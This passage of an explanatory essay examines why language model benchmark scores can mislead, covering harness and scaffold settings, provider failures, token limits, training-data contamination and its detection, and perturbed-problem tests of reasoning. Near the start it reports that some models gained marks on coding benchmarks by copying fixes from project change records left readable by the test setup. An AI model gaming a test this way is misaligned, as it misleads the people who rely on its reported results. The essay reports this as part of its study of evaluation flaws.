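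Ordinary models have also gained marks this way. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' own records of past changes. *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, also from The Decoder, reports that a fairly small model called IQuest-Coder beat much larger ones on SWE-bench because a wrongly configured test environment left the later repairs where the model could read them.

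Length limits also lower models' scores. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens in a response, and a model that reaches the limit stops mid-sentence, sometimes before it has given an answer. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, separated these cases from wrong answers in 2,550 responses. They gave 150 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and 150 multiple-choice science questions to three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models. They told the models to put the answer last.

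Yang and Hou first limited responses to 2,048 tokens. At that limit, 49 of the 450 Qwen responses to the mathematics questions stopped before giving an answer, as did 5 of the 300 DeepSeek responses. None of the 750 responses to the science questions did. When they raised the limit to 8,192 tokens for DeepSeek, all five unfinished cases reached an answer, and three were correct. They did not repeat the Qwen mathematics test with the higher limit, so nobody knows how many of the 49 would have been correct.

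The Qwen and DeepSeek models lost marks for different reasons. At the lower token limit, a rule-based grader marked 77 of the Qwen mathematics responses as incorrect, and 49 of these had run out of tokens. The grader marked 75 DeepSeek responses as incorrect, of which 5 had run out of tokens. Most of the 75 were finished answers, and many of those may have been correct.

Yang and Hou checked this by giving 164 rejected responses to three other language models. All three judged 118 of them correct. At the lower limit, DeepSeek had scored 7.89 percentage points below Qwen under the rule-based grader, but it was 6.89 points ahead after the recheck.

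The reversal is not a fair measure of which model is better, because the recheck covered 70 of DeepSeek's 75 rejected responses at that limit but only 24 of Qwen's 77, giving DeepSeek more chances to gain marks. The three judges could also share the same mistakes, although they were right on all 100 control answers. Still, the comparison shows that the choice of which answers to recheck can change which model scores higher.

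### The same model under different settings

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares evaluators' settings on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Four widely used evaluation programs word the instructions differently and set the temperature at 0, 0.5 or 1. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for the open model gpt-oss, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%.

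Epoch says the differences in this range were not statistically significant, though the range is often read as the effect of the settings. Six percentage points is about 12 questions, and Epoch saw scores vary by a similar amount between runs with the same settings. The wording of the prompt may matter very little for a modern reasoning model on a simple benchmark.

The choice of scaffold matters much more. A scaffold is the software that runs an agent by supplying prompts, giving the model tools and carrying out its commands. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. After reviewing the benchmark, Epoch AI concluded that performance depends as much on the scaffold as on the model's raw capabilities. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded its own scaffold, test environments and token limits, and the key models it retested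 scored significantly higher.

Evaluators do not always run the same questions, either. Epoch leaves out 16 of the 500 problems because they do not run reliably on its computers, and OpenAI used 477 problems for GPT-5. This seems to make little difference. For GPT-5 Mini, leaving out Epoch's 16 problems would lower its score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

Epoch found that scores for openly available models varied most with the company hosting them. It sent the GPQA Diamond questions to the same models through different providers and averaged four runs for each. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with some providers and below 40% with others, according to The Decoder's reading of Epoch's chart. Some providers returned empty or shortened responses, or refused requests because too many had arrived at once. One service never received the correct reasoning-effort setting, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three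 effort levels.

Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers, which it does not do for the scores it normally publishes. Part of the spread therefore reflects how reliable each provider was during testing. An evaluator who did not look at the individual responses could easily mistake these failures for weak reasoning.

How a model is connected to a test can also determine what the model remembers. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and scores higher if it needs fewer actions. The foundation calls the software that connects the model to the game a harness.

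OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores of its model GPT-5.6 Sol to two settings in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise older material instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI benefits from the higher score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without special settings for each company keeps comparisons fair.

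In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways and published the results on the same day. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes that it chooses to write. The provider adapter preserves its hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
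|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap is still 36 points when both setups use the maximum. Reasoning effort makes a large difference with the standard harness and almost none with the adapter. With the standard harness, much of the effort may go into working out again what Astra had already learned, so those results alone could overstate how much reasoning it needs to play these games well.

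ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Many news reports mixed them up. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's adapter score of 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's standard score of 7.8%. Astra's standard score is 62.7%.

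## Test questions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a model's training data. Even when the questions are sound and the grading is fair, contamination undermines the claim that a model can answer questions of a certain kind, because leaked questions no longer represent the ones the model has never seen.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of new questions like Mara's, but 40 of the 200 benchmark questions leaked and it has memorized all 40 answers. It gets those 40 right and about 96 of the other 160, so it scores about 68%. In general, if a share c of the questions leaked and the model's accuracy on new questions is a, the leak can add at most c(1 − a) to the score, or 8 percentage points here. The real gain may be smaller, because models do not memorize everything in their training data.

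### How test questions get into training data

Developers first train a language model on a very large collection of text, much of it from the web, in a stage called pretraining. If someone posts a benchmark online with its answers, the collection may include exact copies of it.

The training data may also include paraphrases of test questions. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, note that people reword benchmark questions when they discuss them online, and that a dishonest developer could reword them to hide the leak. A question about seven cartons of a dozen eggs, 15 of them broken, has the same answer as Mara's question but shares few words with it. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, cites earlier work in which paraphrased and translated questions got past filters that look for matching text.

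Synthetic data is a less obvious source of contamination. Developers often train one model on text that another model wrote, and some of that text may closely resemble benchmark questions. A developer can therefore contaminate a model without handling the test questions.

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model by training it further on chosen examples, such as questions with worked solutions. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) leaked half the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks into the training data at each of these stages. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on leaked questions, with solutions from a stronger model, raised its average score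 by 8.8 points compared with fine-tuning on clean data alone. Leaking the questions only during a short run of reinforcement learning made no significant difference. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning provided scores for the model's own answers but no solutions to copy.

### Measuring the effect with known doses

To measure how much leaked test questions raised a commercial model's score, researchers would need a second version of the model trained without those questions. They therefore train their own models and control how much test data each training set contains.

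The test set of the MATH benchmark has 5,000 competition math problems, which come to about 1.4 million tokens with their solutions. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added between 0 and 3,162 copies of this test set, with solutions, to web text and trained small models, with 34 million to 344 million weights, on the combined text. Each model trained on 20 tokens per weight, or about 6.9 billion tokens for the largest.

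With 10 or fewer copies of the test questions in their training data, the models did little better than uncontaminated models of the same size, which solve almost none of the problems. At around 100 copies, about 2% of the largest model's training text, scores rose sharply to their maximum because the models had memorised the questions. When the team reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, scores fell back to 0.04% or less.

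The team also measured the loss, which is the average of −log p over the tokens of the reference solutions, where p is the probability the model gives to each correct next token. They described it with the formula

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

C is the computing spent on training and R is the number of copies. The second term shrinks as C grows, so E(R) is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing. The estimated E(R) was 3.594 with no copies and 0.035 with 316 copies, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 3% and 97%. Almost all the models trained with a single copy already had a loss below 3.594.

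Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that including one copy of the test in the training data can lower a model's loss more than unlimited computing on clean text. They extrapolate this from very small models, so it is a poor guide to what a large model could learn from clean text. Despite the lower loss, models trained with one copy still solved almost none of the problems.

Memorised solutions were fragile because a model reproduces them one token at a time. If it picks the memorised token with probability 0.99 each time, it will complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. In heavily contaminated models, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 in models trained on 10 copies or fewer. Scores fell more on longer solutions. With very many copies, however, the model gives each successive token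 a higher probability, and the chance of completing the solution eventually stops falling with length.

The 2,048 tasks in Singh's experiment cannot be solved by reasoning. Each shows a database query or a small Python program that needs one value, along with an arbitrary key and four possible values. Singh decided privately which value belongs to which key, so a model that has not seen the answer can only guess and will be right 25% of the time.

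Singh then trained adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves without changing its original weights. For each model and type of task, one adapter was trained on the answers to half the tasks, with each answer repeated 64 times, and a second adapter was trained on the answers to the other half. Every task therefore has a result with exposure to its answer and a result without it, so any difference between the two can't be explained by the leaked tasks being easier.

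| Model and type of task | Accuracy without exposure | Accuracy with exposure | Gain in points | Gain after rewording | Gain after renaming the data fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

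All twelve gains were statistically distinguishable from zero. Their sizes are specific to this experiment, because Singh chose the adapter strength separately for each row and trained only one pair per row. They are not estimates of how much ordinary web data inflates a benchmark score.

The gains survived rewording in Singh's experiment but not in Schaeffer and colleagues', probably because the models had to remember different things. Schaeffer's models memorised long passages and could no longer recall the solution when the question changed. Singh's models learned to connect a key with a value, and the key stayed the same in the reworded tasks. A large model might do either, so a score that survives rewording may still be partly due to test questions in the training data.

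### What further training does

Further training can weaken the effect of a leak. Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models on up to 16 times as much text, all of it new. The extra text lowered the loss on MATH for uncontaminated models but raised it for models trained on enough copies of the test questions, because those copies then made up a smaller share of the training data. The loss began to rise at 32 copies in the smallest models and at a single copy in models with 93 million weights.

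Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the test loss for models trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test questions and raised it for models trained on more. Loss on problems with changed numbers fell in 14 of 17 conditions, so the contaminated models were still learning something useful. They were also forgetting the memorised solutions, and in models this small the forgetting had a larger effect on test loss than the learning. A lower test score after fine-tuning can therefore mean that a model relies less on leaked answers.

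Reinforcement learning had a weaker effect on the larger models that Wang and colleagues contaminated, where it reduced the inflation in scores but did not remove it. They report that their Qwen model had an advantage of 8.8 points over a clean model before reinforcement learning on clean questions. Afterward, its advantage was 7.1 points over a clean model that had no reinforcement learning and 5.0 points over one that had the same further training. For a Llama model, the advantage fell from 7.4 points to 6.3.

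Singh did not test further training, so it is unknown how long the associations in that experiment would last.

### How researchers look for contamination

The most direct method is to search the training data for passages that overlap with the test. This requires access to the data, which few companies give, and it works only if the leaked copy uses much the same words as the test. A match shows only that the model may have seen a question, and Singh stresses that this does not show how much the exposure changed the score.

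Likelihood tests can be used to check whether a model was trained on a question without access to the training data. They rely on the assumption that a model gives unusually high probabilities to text it has seen. The simplest test uses the model's loss on the question, while others use only the least likely tokens or compare the model with a reference model. All of them require token probabilities, which many companies do not provide.

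Lan and colleagues tried one such method on Qwen2.5-Math, whose developers have confirmed training it on the official training questions of GSM8K and MATH. The method flags a benchmark if more than 85% of its questions look suspicious. It found 73% of the MATH questions and 42% of the GSM8K questions suspicious, so it missed both benchmarks. On reworded versions, the figures fell to 19% and 6%. A lower threshold might have caught the verbatim copies, but would probably have missed the reworded ones.

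A related test gives the model the beginning of a question and checks whether it can supply the rest. Given the first 40% of each MATH question, Qwen2.5-Math reached the right answer at least once in 16 attempts for 39% of the questions. Rewording the questions cut that share to 19%.

CoDeC, which Zawalski and colleagues introduced in 2025, places other questions from the same benchmark before each question and checks whether the model then gives that question a lower probability. The CoDeC score is the share of questions for which this happens. The method assumes that examples help a model with unfamiliar material, by showing the format and style, but interfere with its recall of memorised text.

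In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) used CoDeC to check the benchmarks for their own experiments. Qwen3-4B's CoDeC scores were 45.9% on MATH and 28.2% on GSM8K. Pythia-1.4B, whose training data predates both benchmarks, scored 14.9% and 1.3%. A model can therefore score well above zero without any exposure to a benchmark.

A score of zero does not rule out exposure to the test questions either. Senatorov and colleagues made a version of GSM8K that keeps the word problems but gives new meanings to the four arithmetic operations, which the prompt explains. All five models they tested scored 0% on this version, even Falcon3-3B, which had scored 78.1% on the original. The models' exposure to the word problems was presumably the same for both versions.

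The GSM8K scores also do not show that the official test questions leaked. Senatorov and colleagues used about 7,000 problems, more than five times the number in the official test set, so most must have come from the official training questions, which developers are free to use.

Another approach is to write new questions after a model's training cut-off, the date its training data ends, and compare its scores on the old and new sets. This works for any model that people can query, but it assumes that the new questions are as hard as the old ones and do not closely copy them. If the new questions are harder, a model that never trained on the old ones will still score lower on the new set, and will wrongly appear to have seen the old questions in training.

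### Where detection fails in reasoning models

Wang and colleagues tested ten detection methods on models they had contaminated themselves. They scored each method by the probability that it rates a leaked question as more suspicious than one they had held back, so guessing gives 50%. Right after they fine-tuned the Qwen model on data that included the leaked questions, the best method, which compares the model with a reference model, scored 89.1%. The simple loss test scored 75.5%.

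A short run of reinforcement learning on clean questions lowered these scores to 80.1% and 61.3%. After 156 training steps, the loss test and similar methods performed close to chance. Developers often train for far more steps.

The team traced most of the effect to clipping, a rule that limits how far a single update can change the probability of a token. Reinforcement learning lowered the loss test's score by 14.2 points with clipping and by 2.2 points without it. According to their mathematical analysis, which assumes a simplified setting, clipping reduces the influence of unusual correct answers, which are more common on questions the model has not seen. The model's confidence on those questions then rises toward its confidence on the leaked ones, shrinking the difference that detectors rely on. Continued fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the leak in this way.

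Detection worked even less well when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned finished reasoning models on leaked questions with full written solutions. The average scores of four models rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points. The previously best detection method now scored between 52% and 66%, depending on the model. Results for individual benchmarks are rough, because two of the six were AIME exams with only 30 questions each, but the averages show the same pattern.

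The models' confidence had risen by similar amounts on leaked and unseen questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned the knowledge and reasoning in the solutions instead of memorising the exact text. If so, some of the gain may be real improvement on questions of that type. But a model can become more confident without becoming more accurate, so the result does not establish how much of the gain would carry over to a new test.

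### Making the model answer at once

Lan and colleagues argue that a chain of thought hides memorisation, because a capable model can work out the answer whether or not it has memorised it. Their test, the Zero-CoT Probe from May 2026, removes the chain of thought. For an open model, they begin the reply with "The final answer is" and an unclosed answer box, so the model has to continue with an answer. For models available only through a company's service, they ask for only the boxed answer.

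A model that gives the right answer immediately may remember it or may do the calculation internally. To distinguish between the two, Lan and colleagues had a language model write a new version of each benchmark question, with the same structure but different wording and numbers. Two other models checked the new questions. Human reviewers later judged 99 of 100 samples from each benchmark to be accurate, and at least 93 to be as difficult as the originals.

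Two models were tested on training questions from MATH, which both are known to have seen, and on GSM1K, a set of school math problems published after both models' training cut-offs. The figures are accuracy without a chain of thought.

| Model | Questions | Original | Reworded, same numbers | Reworded, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | MATH (seen) | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | MATH (seen) | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
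| DeepSeek-Math | GSM1K (new) | 16.0% | not tested | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM1K (new) | 23.3% | not tested | 22.2% |

Both models did much worse on the MATH questions when the numbers changed, but not on the GSM1K questions. Unlike the likelihood test, the probe also worked on paraphrases. It worked again when the team fine-tuned models on paraphrased questions, applied reinforcement learning, and then tested them on the originals.

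The probe turns the gap into a "contamination confidence" between 0.5 and 1. If p is the probability of a gap at least this large in an uncontaminated model, and p is below about 0.37, then

B = 1 / (−e · p · ln p)  and  confidence = B / (B + 1)

A p-value of 0.05 gives a confidence of 0.71, and a p-value of 0.01 gives 0.89. These are upper limits on the probability of contamination for someone who initially thought it as likely as not, so a confidence of 0.89 means that, for them, the probability is at most 89%.

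On the official test questions, GPT-4o's confidence was 0.86 for GSM8K and 0.98 for a 500-question selection from MATH. GPT-5.1's was about 0.55 for both. Lan and colleagues say they do not know why the two models differ, and they make no claim about GPT-5.1's training data.

The probe may underestimate some leaks. When Qwen2.5-Math had to answer immediately, it solved 33% of the altered GSM8K questions but only 22% of the altered GSM1K questions. GSM1K may be harder to answer without working. Another possibility is that training on GSM8K taught the model to recognise certain types of problem, which would also improve its score on the altered versions and shrink the gap that the probe measures. The method for writing matching questions works only for questions with numbers to change.

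### Whether anyone can rule contamination out

When a benchmark is public and a model's training data is unpublished, outsiders can probably rarely rule out contamination. They cannot search the data, most of the tests they can run fail to detect paraphrased questions, and ordinary reinforcement learning weakens the remaining evidence. Test questions have leaked into leading models' training data, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified.

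New tests can show how much leaked questions could have raised a model's score, though they cannot prove that the model never saw the old ones. GSM1K imitates GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, and Lan and colleagues report that GSM1K's creators found only a minimal drop in frontier models' accuracy on the new questions. Leaked answers therefore cannot explain most of those models' success on school mathematics. The result covers only one subject and models from 2024, so it is little guide to harder benchmarks or later models.

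Models trained after a test is released may have seen its questions. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench therefore add recent questions regularly, which makes scores from different dates harder to compare. Other organisers keep their questions private. This prevents copies from spreading on the web, but testing a model on a company's servers still means sending the questions to that company. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions.

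It is therefore easier to show that contamination had little effect on a score than to show that none occurred. If a model scores about as well on new questions as on old ones of equal difficulty, that is good evidence that any leak had little effect. Without such a comparison, a high score on an old public benchmark is weak evidence of how the model would do on new questions.

### What contamination implies about reasoning

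A model's score is weaker evidence of reasoning if the test questions were in its training data, but the leak does not show that the model cannot reason. A student who has seen an exam in advance may still be able to solve every problem on it.

A model that has memorised test questions may or may not be able to solve new ones. Schaeffer and colleagues' small models scored close to 100% on problems they had memorised and almost zero on altered versions, so their high scores reflected no mathematical ability. Qwen2.5-Math had also seen the GSM8K training questions, and the Zero-CoT Probe found signs that it had memorised some answers. But when Lan and colleagues let the model write out its working, it solved 95.8% of the original questions and 96.2% of those with new wording and numbers, so it could also solve problems of the same kind that it had not seen.

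## Whether a correct answer shows reasoning

A model can get a right answer without working it out even when the question hasn't leaked. It can follow a shortcut, a rule that works on some questions but fails on others that look similar. On the question about Mara's pencils, a model gets 69 whether it recalls the answer, uses the shortcut "multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third", or uses a general method that keeps track of what Mara has. These three approaches can give different answers only when the question changes.

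| Question | Recall | Shortcut | General method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 boxes of 12, gives away 15 pencils | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| 9 boxes of 14, gives away 20 pencils | 69 | 106 | 106 |
| 7 boxes of 12, gives away 2 boxes | 69 | 82 | 60 |

A model can answer a question correctly by reasoning, by recalling the answer, or by using a shortcut. Its score on the original question doesn't show which one it used, and neither does a score on 200 questions if the shortcut works on all of them. Researchers can test for recall by changing the numbers in the question, and for a shortcut by changing the steps needed to solve it.

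A model with more shortcuts could get every row of the table right, so success on altered questions makes it more likely that a model uses a general method but does not prove it. A model that uses a general method can still fail if the new numbers are harder to multiply.

### New numbers in old problems

The best-known test of this kind is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which defines logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal. By that definition, even a correct answer to a familiar question is poor evidence of reasoning.

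The team took 100 questions from the GSM8K test set and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. Each template has rules for filling the blanks, such as requiring one number to divide another so that the answer is a whole number. A program filled each template 50 times, producing 50 sets of 100 questions. The team then compared 25 models' scores on these sets with their scores on the original 100 questions.

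They also made some problems longer. One template asks for the cost of a 60-minute phone call when the price per minute drops after 10 minutes. A version with one more clause adds another price drop after 25 minutes, and a version with two more clauses also gives a 25% discount on bills above $10. These are some of the results:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses |
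|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models probably imitate solution steps from their training data rather than reason logically. They noted that scores varied between sets of problems that required the same steps, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B, and that scores fell faster as the problems grew longer.

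Neither observation is strong evidence. If a model had a 79% chance of solving each question, its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of about 4 points from chance alone, and Gemma's was 3. Longer problems are also harder for people, and a clause does not always add exactly one step. The phone discount, for example, requires both a comparison and a multiplication.

The drop on new names and numbers is better evidence, but it may also be partly due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's score on the original 100 questions as exact. For a score of 88% on 100 questions, the 95% margin of error is about six points, as large as Phi-3.5-mini's drop. In a later version of the paper, they acknowledge that the results are not statistically significant under a test that allows for this uncertainty.

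That test treats the old and new questions as unrelated, although each new question shares a template with an old one. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the open models and took the shared templates into account. For each language model, they fitted

log [p / (1 − p)] = a + bV + u

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, V is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and u is the difficulty of the template. If b is negative, the model does worse on new versions of equally difficult questions. The change was significant for 8 of the 20 models, before any correction for running 20 tests. The other 12 may also be slightly less accurate on new versions, since a comparison of 100 templates can miss small drops.

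Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals. They measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. Mara's question, with 12, 7 and 15, scores about 3.1, and a version with 120, 70 and 150 scores about 6.1. When they included this sum in the formula, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

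The remaining drops seem to have different causes. Phi-2, a small model, did as well on the new questions as on the old ones when it wrote a Python function and a computer did the calculations, so it probably struggled more with arithmetic than with setting up the problems. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, the most likely explanation is that they relied on patterns from their training data. These are inferences from the models' answers, and Długosz and colleagues say that confirming them would require examining the models' internal processing.

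The evidence therefore weakens the original claim that language models in general cannot reason about school mathematics. Some small models of 2024 relied on familiar versions of the questions, but GPT-4o and o1-mini scored almost as well when the names and numbers changed. The re-evaluation did not include newer models or any proprietary ones.

### Familiar problems with unfamiliar answers

Changing the required steps is a harder test than changing the numbers. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) altered 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, using simple changes that left the original method usable and hard changes that made it unsuitable. Every model did worse after the hard changes. Part of that drop could be due to the new problems being harder, but many of the errors came from models applying a familiar technique without checking whether it still fitted, which is the same shortcut as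 in the pencil table.

If researchers make a famous problem easier, added difficulty can't explain a model's failure to solve it. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes "unpuzzles", well-known puzzles made trivial by a small change. Even reasoning models gave the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time. Every model did better when the same trivial problem appeared in a different setting, so the models could solve it, but its resemblance to a famous puzzle interfered.

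*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) found a similar effect in nine newer models. It paired each genuine riddle with a question that looked like a riddle but had a literal answer. An invented example is "What has hands and can clap?", which resembles the riddle about a clock, although the answer is a person. All nine models did better on the genuine riddles.

The study also measured how well each model had memorised each riddle. Greater memorisation multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 on the original riddle and by 0.76 on its altered version. This suggests that the models relied on recall, because memorising the original should not make the altered version harder if they worked out each riddle from its content. But recall was not the whole process, because the models reasoned more literally about the altered riddles than about the originals.

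A good control pairs a change that alters the answer with one that does not. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) does this for school mathematics by editing the numbers in one version of a problem and only paraphrasing the other. A model that recalls the answer will tend to give the old one for both versions, while a model that reasons should change its answer only when the numbers change. Changes that do not affect the answer can be a much weaker test of a strong model. The scores of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by only 3% and 8% on average in the *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), which alters the text of competition problems.

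### Mechanical benchmarks

Altered problems still depend on good originals. In a mechanical benchmark, a program instead generates as many new problems as needed from a simple rule, each with an exact answer. The problems require almost no factual knowledge, and a model cannot memorise them all.

In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan described one such test from Stanford University. A model sees a sequence such as "a, a, a, a, a" and must reply with the number of items. The researchers tested 126 language model variants without access to tools.

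The test begins at a length L of 32. The program draws 16 random lengths between 0.8L and 1.2L, asks the model to count a sequence of each length, and calculates

error = (1/16) Σ |model's count − true count| / L

If the error is below 5%, the program moves to longer sequences. After a failure, it narrows down the limit by testing lengths between the longest success and the shortest failure. Always guessing L would not pass, because the true lengths differ from L by 10% on average. However, at a length of 100, the model could be wrong by four items every time and still pass.

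Every model had a counting limit far below the length of text it can accept. Errors rose abruptly near that limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted accurately over a long range and then began to give round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, even when the true count was far from them. In a harder task, models had to count records in which two symbols matched, and the best model managed 416 matches.

Reasoning versions of models often used several times as many tokens as the standard versions but gained little or even lost capacity. GPT-5.4 mini made more counting errors when it had to answer a reasoning or coding question while counting than when the added text was irrelevant code of the same length. A second counting task interfered less than those questions did.

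Counting capacity correlated only weakly to moderately with scores on GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. A high score on those benchmarks therefore doesn't reliably show how long a model can apply a simple rule. Among models trained after ARC-AGI-2 came out, however, the correlation with ARC-AGI-2 scores was strong. Dai and Fan think newer models have become familiar with that benchmark's format, so their remaining errors reflect limits on how much they can keep track of. Another explanation is that newer models have improved at both tasks.

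The safer conclusion from these failures is that a model may apply a rule correctly only over a limited length, so a correct short count is weak evidence that it can do a long one. The researchers' inference that models lack a general ability to follow rules goes further than the results require. Someone counting a page of identical letters by eye will also lose their place, even if they understand counting. The prompt also asked for a single number, which discouraged models from numbering the items in writing.

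Generated problems can also show whether a model finds an efficient method. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) took logic problems with 50 conditions and added a copy of each condition under new names. Noticing the repetition would save half the work, but the models found the doubled problems about as hard as problems with 100 different conditions, and their written reasoning rarely mentioned the repetition.

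### The dispute over The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, another team at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely beyond a certain complexity. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four types of generated puzzle and used a simulator to check every move.

One of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. A player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for 5 disks and 255 for 8. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

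The team also ran standard, non-reasoning versions of Claude and DeepSeek. These matched or beat the reasoning versions on the easiest puzzles but fell behind on moderately difficult ones. All the models scored close to zero on the hardest. As the puzzles neared that difficulty, the reasoning models wrote less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi or for a puzzle about swapping checkers did not help much.

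Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the test itself caused some of these failures. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but the evaluation counted these cases as failures by the models. Shojaee and colleagues later removed those cases from their analysis, but pointed out that most of the models had already failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

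Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi tested how much a model could write. At about ten tokens per move, the solution takes roughly 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, which is over the 64,000-token limit. Models therefore could not write out the solutions for more than 12 disks, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those puzzles. The limit does not explain why models failed at around 8 disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens.

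According to Lawsen, models sometimes stop early because the list of moves is long, and one model wrote that this was why it was stopping. But many answers contained illegal moves well before the end. With 8 disks, the first mistake typically came at around move 40 of 255. A constant chance of error cannot easily explain this. If every move had a 1-in-40 chance of being wrong, a model would complete the 31 moves for 5 disks less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost every time. Setting the temperature to 0 did not prevent the collapse in DeepSeek-R1.

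Lawsen asked models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, although he ran only a few trials. The result shows that a model can produce the right procedure without being able to carry out every move in text. It is weak evidence that the model worked out the procedure itself, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise and its solution is probably in the training data.

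Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. To shorten each reply, they asked for only a few moves at a time and continued from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks. In River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. It had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the puzzle that had defeated most of Apple's models.

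The decline on the Tower of Hanoi is therefore real for models of early 2025, and output limits explain only part of it. The claim of a general collapse in River Crossing does not hold, because the test included impossible puzzles and a different model solved much larger puzzles. There is also no good reason to treat 8 disks as a permanent limit on reasoning models. The dispute shows that a wrong answer can be as hard to interpret as a correct one, since a model may know a procedure and still fail to carry it out.

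### Defining a concept and applying it

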